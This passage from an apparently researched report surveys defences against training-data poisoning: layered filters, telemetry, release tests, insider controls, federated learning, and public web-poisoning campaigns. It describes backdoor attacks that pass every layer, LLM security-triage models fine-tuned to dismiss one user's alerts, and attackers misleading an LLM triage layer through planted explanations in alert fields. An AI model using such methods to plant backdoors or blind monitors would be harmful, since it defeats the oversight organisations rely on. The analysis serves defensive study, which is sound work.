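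The loss of recall also overstates the damage. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, hardly changed, so the detector still ranked files almost as well as before. It flagged fewer files of both kinds because the threshold for calling a file malicious rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The threshold probably rose because the detector was tuned for few false positives, and malware labelled as harmless looks like a false positive during tuning. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost recall but cause more false alarms.

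A team can easily notice a jump of that size if it records the threshold at every retraining. This check needs no clean data and works without recognising any poisoned files, so it complements the filters better than a fourth filter would.

The experiment used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning. When the pipeline correctly labelled the poisoned files as malware, the detector's performance stayed stable.

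### When one layer does all the work

Two studies from 2026 switched defensive layers on and off in systems that look up documents before a language model answers. The attackers planted false documents in the library but did not tamper with the model's training. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about poisoned training data, but the ways the layers failed are relevant to any layered defence.

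*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense with three layers. The first screens documents on arrival, the second ranks retrieved documents by trust, and the third takes a vote among language models from three companies. On a library of 2.7 million passages, the three layers together cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%, and the screening layer accounted for essentially all of that reduction.

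The attacker then stopped copying the target question into each document and gave each one an ordinary title. The screening layer now blocked none of the 500 false documents, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. On a second library the figures were 85% and 86%. The voting models came from different companies, but they all read the same retrieved documents. In one set of tests, their agreement reached 0.96 where the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. Two of the layers were useless on their own, and a test with all the layers switched on would not have revealed this.

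*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests all eight combinations of three layers on questions about UK building rules. The first layer admits text only from documents whose hashes are on an approved list. The second compares relationships extracted from the documents with a table of known facts, and the third checks the answer against the evidence it cites.

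| Layers in use | Attack success | Correct answers to attacked questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not compared here | About 42% |
| Approved list only | 2.3% | 86% |
| All three | 0% | 17% |

The attack never succeeded against the full stack, because the stack refused to answer 80% of the questions. On attacked questions, it gave fewer correct answers than the undefended system. The approved list raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 percentage points on its own but by only 14.8 when the answer check was also running, so its contribution depends on which other layers are in use. The table of facts had no measurable effect, partly because it covered only about half of the questions.

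A few attacks still got past the approved list. When the system indexed a document, it wrote short descriptions of the things mentioned in it, and some of these descriptions repeated the false claim. None of the three layers inspected the descriptions. The mail provider might have a similar gap if its staff calculate a table of sender reputations from customer reports before the record filters run.

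Extra layers are sometimes worth having. *TRIS* (2026) tested another three-layer defence for document libraries. The second layer alone cut the success rate of a simple attack from 67% to 4%, but it had little effect on a stronger attack that used knowledge of the system's internals, which still succeeded about 71% of the time. The first and third layers together reduced the stronger attack's success rate to 27.8%, and adding the second reduced it no further. All three layers together were less effective against the simple attack than the first two alone, because the third sometimes discarded correct passages.

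### Which layers catch which attacks

A single detection rate hides differences between attacks. *TraceGuard* (2026) therefore reports results separately for each attack in a mixed dataset of 100,000 examples, 600 of them poisoned. Its filter caught at least 90% of the poison from three of four attacks while removing 5% of the data. If one attack supplies only 30 of the 600 poisoned examples, a filter can miss all 30 and still catch 95% of the poison overall.

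*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) describes an attack that a team monitoring only overall accuracy has little chance of noticing. The model identifies vehicles by sound, and about 3% of the recordings are of trucks. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made the model misclassify 95.7% of trucks, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. An attack on one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the recordings. Measuring accuracy separately for trucks would reveal the problem at once.

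Dahme also lists which controls catch wrong labels and which catch backdoors. Digital file signatures appear under both, but they catch only changes the attacker makes after the file was signed.

The next table applies the same approach to the mail provider and, in the last row, to a language model the provider fine-tunes for customer service. The entries are judgements based on how each layer works, not measured rates.

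| Attack | Alerts on single records | Telemetry on daily data | Release tests | Insider controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass false reports: thousands of accounts mark spam as legitimate | **Partly.** The label may not fit the content, but each report can look like a customer's mistake | **Catches.** Reports and new accounts rise sharply | **Catches** it if the new filter passes known spam | **Misses.** Customers are allowed to report mail |
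| Few-document backdoor: about 250 poisoned items | **Partly.** Random text stands out; natural text does not | **Misses.** Too few records to move a total | **Mostly misses.** The tests lack the trigger, though a scanner may find some fixed responses | **Misses** items that arrive through normal collection |
| Delayed backdoor: next year's date as the trigger, as in Kaspersky's experiment | **Partly.** A rule against future dates works, if staff thought of it | **Partly.** A count of future dates would rise | **Misses.** No current mail has the trigger | **Misses** mail sent from outside |
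| Insider edit: an engineer changes stored labels | **Mostly misses.** She can read the rules and stay within them | **Partly.** A bulk change shows; a few hundred labels may not | **Partly.** They work if they cover her target and she cannot edit them | **Catches.** The signature no longer matches, and the log names her account |
| Corrupted supplier: every record in a purchased dataset is poisoned | **Misses** poison like Phantom Transfer's, which looks like clean data | **Mostly misses** a first delivery, since no history exists for comparison | **Partly.** They work if the questions cover the changed subject | **Partly.** A record of origin can show who or what wrote the data; a signature cannot show that it is sound |

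Mass reports and insider edits each face at least one strong layer, but the backdoors do not. A few hundred natural-looking records from outside could pass every layer in the second row. These attacks correspond to the 10% in the opening calculation. More sensitive thresholds would help little against records that look so ordinary. The provider would gain more from limiting how many records one outsider can contribute, and from keeping old models and data so that it can recover after someone uses the trigger.

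Several defences in the same column can also fail together. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested existing filters and voting methods on an attack against malware detectors. The poisoned files were valid programs that resembled normal training data. A few defences weakened the attack in particular cases, but for most combinations of detector and defence it remained about as successful as with no defence. Most of these methods rely on poisoned data looking different from clean data, and a combination of them would still rely on that difference.

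### Shared points of failure

Layers that detect different attacks can still depend on the same account, data or model. An attacker who controls that shared dependency can disable several layers at once.

Suppose one automated account at the mail provider loads customer reports, calculates the daily totals and sets the alert thresholds. Someone who steals its password can add 10,000 false reports and raise the threshold so that they trigger no alert. The attacker needs only one password to get past both layers shown on the organisation chart. Separate accounts help only if no single administrator can reset them all.

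Attackers can also poison a system through its telemetry. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a coding assistant that recommends software libraries according to how often they have worked for users. An attacker sends false reports that secure libraries fail and a malicious one succeeds, and the assistant starts to recommend the malicious one. The paper suggests three checks: comparing the events that clients sent with those that arrived, looking for a single source that supplies most of the results, and auditing changes to the rules that define success. If the mail provider's apps record sending one million reports and the training database receives 1,010,000, staff know to look for the source of the extra 10,000, even if the dashboard shows nothing unusual.

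Alerts on records, totals and staff activity all compare new data with past data that the team assumes is clean. Rubinstein and colleagues showed that an attacker can corrupt that past data, and the problem extends beyond the one detector they studied. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on "normal" readings from a water treatment testbed after mixing in attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the clean data. Detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours degraded most, probably because each planted reading gives later attack readings a neighbour in the "normal" data. Four others, including principal component analysis (PCA), stayed relatively stable.

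That PCA result seems to contradict the Abilene experiments, in which slow poisoning badly damaged a PCA detector. The difference probably comes from the attacks. Rubinstein's team designed junk traffic to exploit PCA, while Ozbek and colleagues inserted attack readings chosen at random or for their closeness to the average. Ozbek's team also set the alarm thresholds on clean data, which a poisoned system might not have. Good results on clean data did not predict which detectors would withstand poisoning, so a team has to test each one on deliberately contaminated data.

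All three malware filters learned from the same reserved portion of the data, so anyone who corrupted it could mislead all three. The mail provider would be just as exposed if its record filter, daily baseline and release test all relied on the same few thousand checked messages. To reduce that risk, it could have different staff choose a separate set for each. Checking by hand does not guarantee that the messages are clean, however. *SAGE* notes that people cannot reliably verify "clean" examples for the kinds of attack it studies.

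A language model can dismiss false alarms before they reach staff, which makes it practical to run several layers that raise many of them. But every alert must then pass through that one model. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, poisoned two small models to ignore one user, "Alice", by fine-tuning them on about 1,000 invented security alerts plus 100 malicious alerts from Alice labelled as harmless.

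| Model and training | Accuracy on the general test | Malicious alerts from Alice dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, no fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

A team that compared the poisoned models only with the untuned ones would think they were a big improvement. It would then never see alerts about Alice's account, however many other layers raised them. If the provider used such a model to sort its own alerts, an insider could tamper with the data using an account the model had learned to ignore.

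The comparison with untuned models makes the poisoned ones look better than they were. In the original dataset, 85% of the alerts were harmless, so a program that called every alert harmless would score 85% on a test with that mix, slightly more than either poisoned model. The clean Llama model scored 13 points higher than the poisoned one. A team that trained its own clean version, or counted missed attacks separately, would have had good reason to reject the poisoned one. For Qwen the difference was only about three points, and even the clean version dismissed most of Alice's malicious alerts. The alerts were much simpler than real ones, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but gives little idea of how often it would work in practice.

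Even an unpoisoned model can be a risky last layer. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's logs and 26 types of attack, including insiders who misuse privileged access. Language models removed 90% of the false alarms they received, but they also left no alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached them. Attackers could raise that share by writing innocent explanations into fields the models read.

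Canale limited the damage with fixed rules that the model cannot override. The most serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close any other alert only if it is at least 90% confident. In three simulated companies, the system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model wrongly dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of attacks and the model wrongly dismissed four. The system found 17% of attacks of types held back during tuning.

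The simulation did not include a poisoned model, but the rules would also limit the damage one could do. About 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided, so a model poisoned to ignore every alert could have hidden at most the remaining 20%. The rules themselves would need protection, because an insider who could edit them could send every alert to the model.

### No test of all the layers together

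No published experiment appears to vary data alerts, telemetry and insider controls together, and studies with similar aims test something narrower. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for security throughout a model's life, reports a miss rate of about 22% with 15% of the training data poisoned, compared with 30% to 40% for three other training methods. That result supports the framework's training method, but it does not show what access limits or monitoring would add. A study by He varied three layers properly, but did not include an attacker who could edit the approved list. Canale simulated insiders who stole data or misused their access, but none who poisoned a model.

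Any figure for the combined protection of a real pipeline is a guess until someone tests all eight combinations of the three kinds of defence, from none to all, against the five attacks in the table above. Each of these 40 tests should measure clean data lost and alerts per day as well as attacks stopped. The insider attacks would be the hardest to arrange, because somebody who knows the defences has to design them.

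A team can still measure the overlap between its own layers by poisoning a copy of its pipeline and recording which layers raise an alert, both when all are running and when each runs alone. Showing that the miss rate is very low takes many attempts. If 50 planted attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. To support the 0.8% from the opening calculation, the team would need about 375 planted attacks, all of them failing, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack it planted.

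## What experience in real organisations shows

A team that attacks a copy of its own pipeline learns which attacks it can stop. To decide how much to spend on defence, it also needs to know how often poisoning happens and whether cheap measures work in live systems. Surveys give some idea of how often poisoning happens, and a long debate about federated learning is relevant to whether cheap measures work.

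### What organisations report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each one they spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security. When they asked which attack would harm the organisation most, ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack. Six chose model stealing, and four chose backdoored models, which the researchers counted separately from poisoning. (The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.)

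The ranking reflects what the organisations feared, and the researchers did not count actual incidents. They suspected that the fame of Tay, Microsoft's corrupted chatbot, had influenced the ranking. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its choice.

Few of the organisations had done much about the threat. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted such attacks because large companies had released them. The sample had no startups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, so less security-minded organisations were probably no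 better prepared.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 anonymous practitioners about actual incidents. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows, and the researchers then asked for a short description.

| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach or privacy problem | 6 |
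| Other ordinary security incidents, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Two of the practitioners (1.4%) described poisoning. One wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other clearly described an insider attack. Employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models.

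Grosse and colleagues recruited the 139 people through personal contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. Even in a random sample of that size, two cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 5%. The question also had no time limit, so the result is not an annual rate.

Another practitioner described a false alarm in which a new model performed worse than the previous one. This looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter that had let one family of malware dominate the training data. A survey with only tick boxes might have recorded this as an attack.

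The survey also included an invented threat, in which altered training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some reported high concern about it. Fewer than a third said they knew much about attacks on machine learning. Those who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work most often gave the reason that no outsider could reach their data. Keeping outsiders out would not have protected the company with the resentful labellers, who had access as part of their job.

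In *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), 26% of 3,001 security staff in the UK and US said their business had experienced AI data poisoning in the past 12 months, about 18 times the share in the earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues. Companies used far more AI by 2025, so some increase is likely, but the figure is hard to accept because it would make poisoning more common than ransomware (19%) and almost as common as phishing (30%). In the same survey, 71% said their organisation had been fined over data protection within a year, which suggests that many people answered loosely. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, commissioned the survey, and the report describes no individual case of poisoning. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that security staff now worry about poisoning than of how many have seen it.

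IBM's annual study of data breaches covers attacks on AI models or applications, a broader category than poisoning. In IBM (2025), 13% of organisations reported such an attack and 8% did not know whether they had suffered one. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the share reporting one at roughly one in five. All 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the share among companies in general is probably lower. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the most common causes were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27% of the incidents) and badly configured cloud services (another 27%). IBM's summary gives no separate figure for poisoning.

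The IBM figures offer some support for access controls. Among the organisations that reported an attack on their AI, 92% lacked proper access controls for it, while 40% of all organisations said they used such controls. If both figures describe the same 602 organisations and the same kind of control, about 4% of those with controls reported an attack, compared with about 31% of those without. But the two questions may have used different definitions of access controls, and a company that has just been attacked may judge its controls more harshly. Companies careful enough to use access controls may also differ from the rest in other ways.

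The ranking of fears may have changed since 2020. For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the security company Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries. According to the chapter *The Attack Surface*, 61% named the exposure of sensitive data among their main concerns about AI, and 34% named risks to the integrity of models, including poisoning. Kumar and colleagues asked for a single worst attack, so the two surveys are not directly comparable. Many companies in 2026 also use chatbots that someone else trained, and they have more reason to worry about what employees type into them than about the training data.

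### How many devices can an attacker control?

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without sending their data to a central server. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method to predict the next word. In each round, the server picks a small group of phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and starts another round.

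An attacker can feed false examples to the phones he controls, or break into their software and rewrite the updates directly. Researchers had shown that such attacks can ruin a model, but they usually assumed that the attacker controls a large share of the devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that this was unrealistic. For some of the strongest attacks, researchers had assumed that up to 25% of devices were compromised. Gboard has about a billion installations, so that would mean 250 million phones.

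Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% a practical upper limit for attackers who supply false data, and 0.01% for those who rewrite updates. They based these limits on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of compromised phones. The table shows what different shares of compromised phones would mean for a system with a billion phones that picks 50 at random for each round.

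| Share compromised | Phones the attacker needs | Chance that a round includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 million | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 million | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.5% |

At the lowest share, 199 of every 200 rounds contain no compromised phone, so the model learns mostly from uncompromised phones. Cost is another obstacle. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion, while 100,000 would cost $2.5 million. The attacker could break into other people's phones instead, but would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. Their argument applies well to criminals, but less well to a government or an activist group that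 wants to cause damage rather than make money.

The researchers simulated attacks on three datasets, with between 1,000 and 34,000 devices. The figures below are for plain averaging, which has no defence.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Rewritten updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
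| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. For FEMNIST, its results section instead reports a loss of about five points from false data and about two from rewritten updates. If the larger figures are right, a loss of nine or ten points is serious, and the claim that even undefended systems are highly robust overstates their robustness to rewritten updates.

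The claim is much stronger for systems with a simple defence. One such defence is norm-bounding, which limits the size of each update. The server treats an update *u* as a list of numbers, measures its length ‖*u*‖, and shrinks it if the length exceeds a limit *τ*:

*u* becomes *u* × *τ* / ‖*u*‖ if ‖*u*‖ > *τ*

If norm-bounding sets a limit of 2, the server multiplies an update of length 50 by 0.04. The attacker's phone can still send an update that harms the model, but the server shrinks it to the limit. With norm-bounding or either of two more complicated defences, the attacks lowered accuracy by no more than about one point at the practical shares of compromised devices. In most settings the loss stayed below one point even with 1% of devices compromised. When the attacker controlled 0.1% of devices and rewrote their updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than five points with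 norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two defences.

Norm-bounding also left accuracy on the photographs unchanged at 86.6% when there was no attack. Krum, a well-known defence that keeps only the update most similar to its neighbours, reduced accuracy to 46.9%. Limiting how many examples each device may contribute was also highly effective against false data. This is the same idea as a cap on reports per account at the mail provider.

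These results have three limits. They cover only indiscriminate poisoning, so they don't show that norm-bounding stops backdoors. They also assume the operator already blocks fake devices. Finally, the researchers compared the highest accuracy the model reached during training, with and without the attack. An operator gets that accuracy only by testing the model regularly and keeping the best version, so the reported robustness partly depends on good release testing. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of real deployments but also an interest in the conclusion.

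### Backdoors and the replies

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 devices, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten at random in each round. The devices differed in their data, speed and network connections, so some sent poor updates or dropped out. They tested six attacks on images, text and tables of data, with no defence in place, and measured each backdoor's success over the last tenth of the training rounds instead of only the final round.

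Several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets under the idealised conditions of earlier papers, but under the new conditions the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. Several backdoors still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. On Texas100, a set of tabular records, one attack remained consistently effective while three others did much worse. On Purchase100, one attack succeeded when a particular share of devices was malicious, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at that same share, so an operator would have noticed. A larger share of malicious devices did not always make the backdoor stronger.

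Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors are a real threat, but more selective and unstable than earlier research suggested. This does not contradict the 2021 result, because the two studies tested different kinds of attack. The 2026 simulation also had only 100 devices, so even a single attacker made up 1% of the total. The attacker's share was therefore at least ten times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical.

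One of their arguments makes attacks look harder than they are. They calculate that if each device has a 10% chance of selection, the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row is 0.001%, but this is true only of one particular device. If ten of the 100 devices are malicious, the chance that at least one of them is selected in all five rounds is about 13%.

They also list nine industry platforms for federated learning, seven of which have no stated protection against poisoning. Even if simple defences work, many operators would have to add them themselves, and the analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed might not have known they needed to.

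Other researchers think that studies like these underestimate attackers. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, agree that controlling hundreds of thousands of phones from a central server is impractical, since it takes a lot of communication and is easy to detect. They argue that an attacker doesn't need central control, because malware could spread through infected apps or software updates, and each infected phone could then poison its own model updates without contacting the others. Their attack got past eight defences in simulations on six datasets. They point to real malware that has infected phones without central coordination of this kind, but they name no case in which malware poisoned a federated model.

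The paper also summarises an earlier reply, that attackers could imitate phones with software instead of breaking into real ones. Mouri and colleagues consider this less realistic than malware, because an operator that verifies its devices could detect the imitations. Shejwalkar and colleagues simply assume that operators do this.

A third reply is that even a sophisticated defence can fail against a strong attacker. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an attack that uses only correctly labelled data and changes which examples a compromised device trains on. The attack reduced accuracy by about 9% despite FLTrust, one of the strongest defences at the time. But Liu and colleagues let the attacker control up to 10% of the devices, a hundred times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for false data, so their result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against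 a weak attacker.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many devices an attacker can control, which nobody in the dispute has measured in a live system. The answer also depends on the size of the system. In the F-Secure experiments, one computer among 247 was enough to change the model. That computer was 0.4% of the total, already four times the upper limit of 0.1%, and the server used reports from every computer instead of a random few. A keyboard with a billion users is much better protected by its size.

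Size offers no such protection to a group of banks or hospitals that train a model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues found false data from users ineffective in such groups, even without a defence. They did not test rewritten updates there because they thought it unlikely that anyone would break into a professionally run organisation bound by contract. But an insider, such as the ByteDance intern, does not need to break in.

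The mail provider resembles the weaker cases because its filter learns from every report and anyone can open an account. The provider should not rely on a limit of 0.1% unless it can also show that fake accounts rarely get through.

### Campaigns to poison the web

In 2026 some opponents of AI began to organise poisoning openly. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project, launched in early January, that asks website owners to place hidden links to poisoned computer code where the programs that collect training data will find them. The code contains logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, the organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. A single anonymous source told The Register, which first reported the story, that the members work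 for major US AI companies, but such employment would not necessarily let them change the companies' training data.

When Landymore wrote, it was unclear how many websites would take part and whether AI companies could filter the material out. No company appears to have reported a damaged model since.

A rough calculation suggests that Poison Fountain faces a difficult task. The project aims to make models worse in general, and the success of such attacks, including the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, usually depends on the share of bad data. To supply even 0.1% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, Banerjee and Aarne's example of a large one, the project would need 100 billion tokens, or 100 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. Nobody knows what share of faulty code would do noticeable harm, and the share needed could be smaller if measured against only the code in the training set. But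 the stream of poisoned material is public, so AI companies can download it and train a filter on it. A filter of this kind was the only defence that fully stopped a Phantom Transfer attack.

A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI has had a more visible effect. It began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members post false stories in the style of personal accounts, which AI companies value as data. In June, AI-generated search results on DuckDuckGo stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from J.D. Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to the campaign, which had made Vance's supposed death from rabies a running joke, and partly to the AI's mistakes in combining sources.

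Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who tested how quickly chatbots would pick up a false claim. He published an article that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, this was probably not poisoning in the strict sense. One day is almost certainly too short for companies to collect the page, train new models on it and release them, so the chatbots most likely found the article by searching the web when someone asked a question.

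A search tool recovers once its operator removes or ignores the false pages. But those pages could later enter a training set, so a company should keep a record of known campaigns and exclude their pages from both the search tool and the training data.

*Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that gives nonsense text to the automated collectors that overload many websites. Website owners who use it hope to make collecting data so unprofitable that companies stop. The tool can serve that aim without damaging any model, because detecting and discarding the nonsense costs companies money.

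All these campaigns are public, which makes them easier to study and filter. A small group trying to plant a backdoor would need far fewer pages and would have good reason to keep its work secret.

### Why the record is so thin

The number of public poisoning cases depends on how many attacks succeed, how many victims notice, and how many of those publish. Suppose 1,000 companies train models on outside data, and attackers poison 50 of them in a year. If 20% of the victims notice and 10% of those publish, one case becomes public. One case would also become public if attackers poisoned a single company that noticed and published, so the same number of public cases can result from 50 times as much poisoning.

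Many victims of poisoning would probably not notice it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026, and a third could not say whether their organisation had suffered an AI-powered attack. That term refers to attacks carried out with AI rather than attacks on AI systems, but poisoning is probably even harder to recognise. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. A backdoor may leave no trace until someone uses the trigger.

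Teams that notice a problem may misjudge its cause. One practitioner traced a problem to a badly configured filter, but a less careful team might have reported an attack. A team can also easily dismiss real poisoning as drift or bad luck and retrain the model without looking further.

Companies also have little reason to publish reports of incidents, which can alarm customers and show other attackers what works. Even in the anonymous survey by Grosse and colleagues, nine of the 24 people who reported an incident gave no usable details, and one person declined to take part because of confidentiality. Companies that do publish often leave out information outsiders would need to judge the defence, as Google did in its account of the mass reports against Gmail.

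If the mail provider finds no poisoning for a year, its defences may have deterred attackers, nobody may have tried, or its detectors may have missed everything. Planting test attacks can help the provider tell these explanations apart. If the detectors catch 90% of planted campaigns, they have only a one in a thousand chance of missing all of three similar real ones. A year without alerts would then be fairly good evidence that few such attacks took place, though it would not show whether the defences deterred attackers. It would provide very little evidence about kinds of poisoning that the team never planted.

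The evidence from live systems also differs between the layers.

| Layer | Evidence from real organisations | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on single records | Very little; most detection rates come from public datasets with planted poison | How many attacks and false alarms a detector would produce on a company's own data over months |
| Telemetry on daily data | Google saw at least four mass-report campaigns against Gmail; F-Secure's detector raised about 40 alerts a day for three months | How much poison either company missed |
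| Release tests | Kaspersky attacked its own filter in an experiment; one practitioner's team saw that a new model was worse than the last and traced the fault | Whether such a test has stopped targeted poisoning before release |
| Insider controls | Oxford's trials found one staged insider; labelling staff, the ByteDance intern and whoever changed Grok's instructions all got past the controls in place | How often controls prevent tampering with training data |
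| Limits on each contributor | Simulations of federated learning; no published field trial | How many devices or accounts real attackers control |

Insider controls have the clearest record of failure, but they are not necessarily the weakest layer. Sabotage by an employee leaves a suspect and often a dispute, so it is more likely to become public than a few hundred false records from an unknown sender. Successes rarely become public, because a company has no incident to report when a reviewer refuses a suspicious change to the training data. Companies could publish counts of refused changes, quarantined batches and rejected models without naming customers or revealing thresholds, but none appears to do so.
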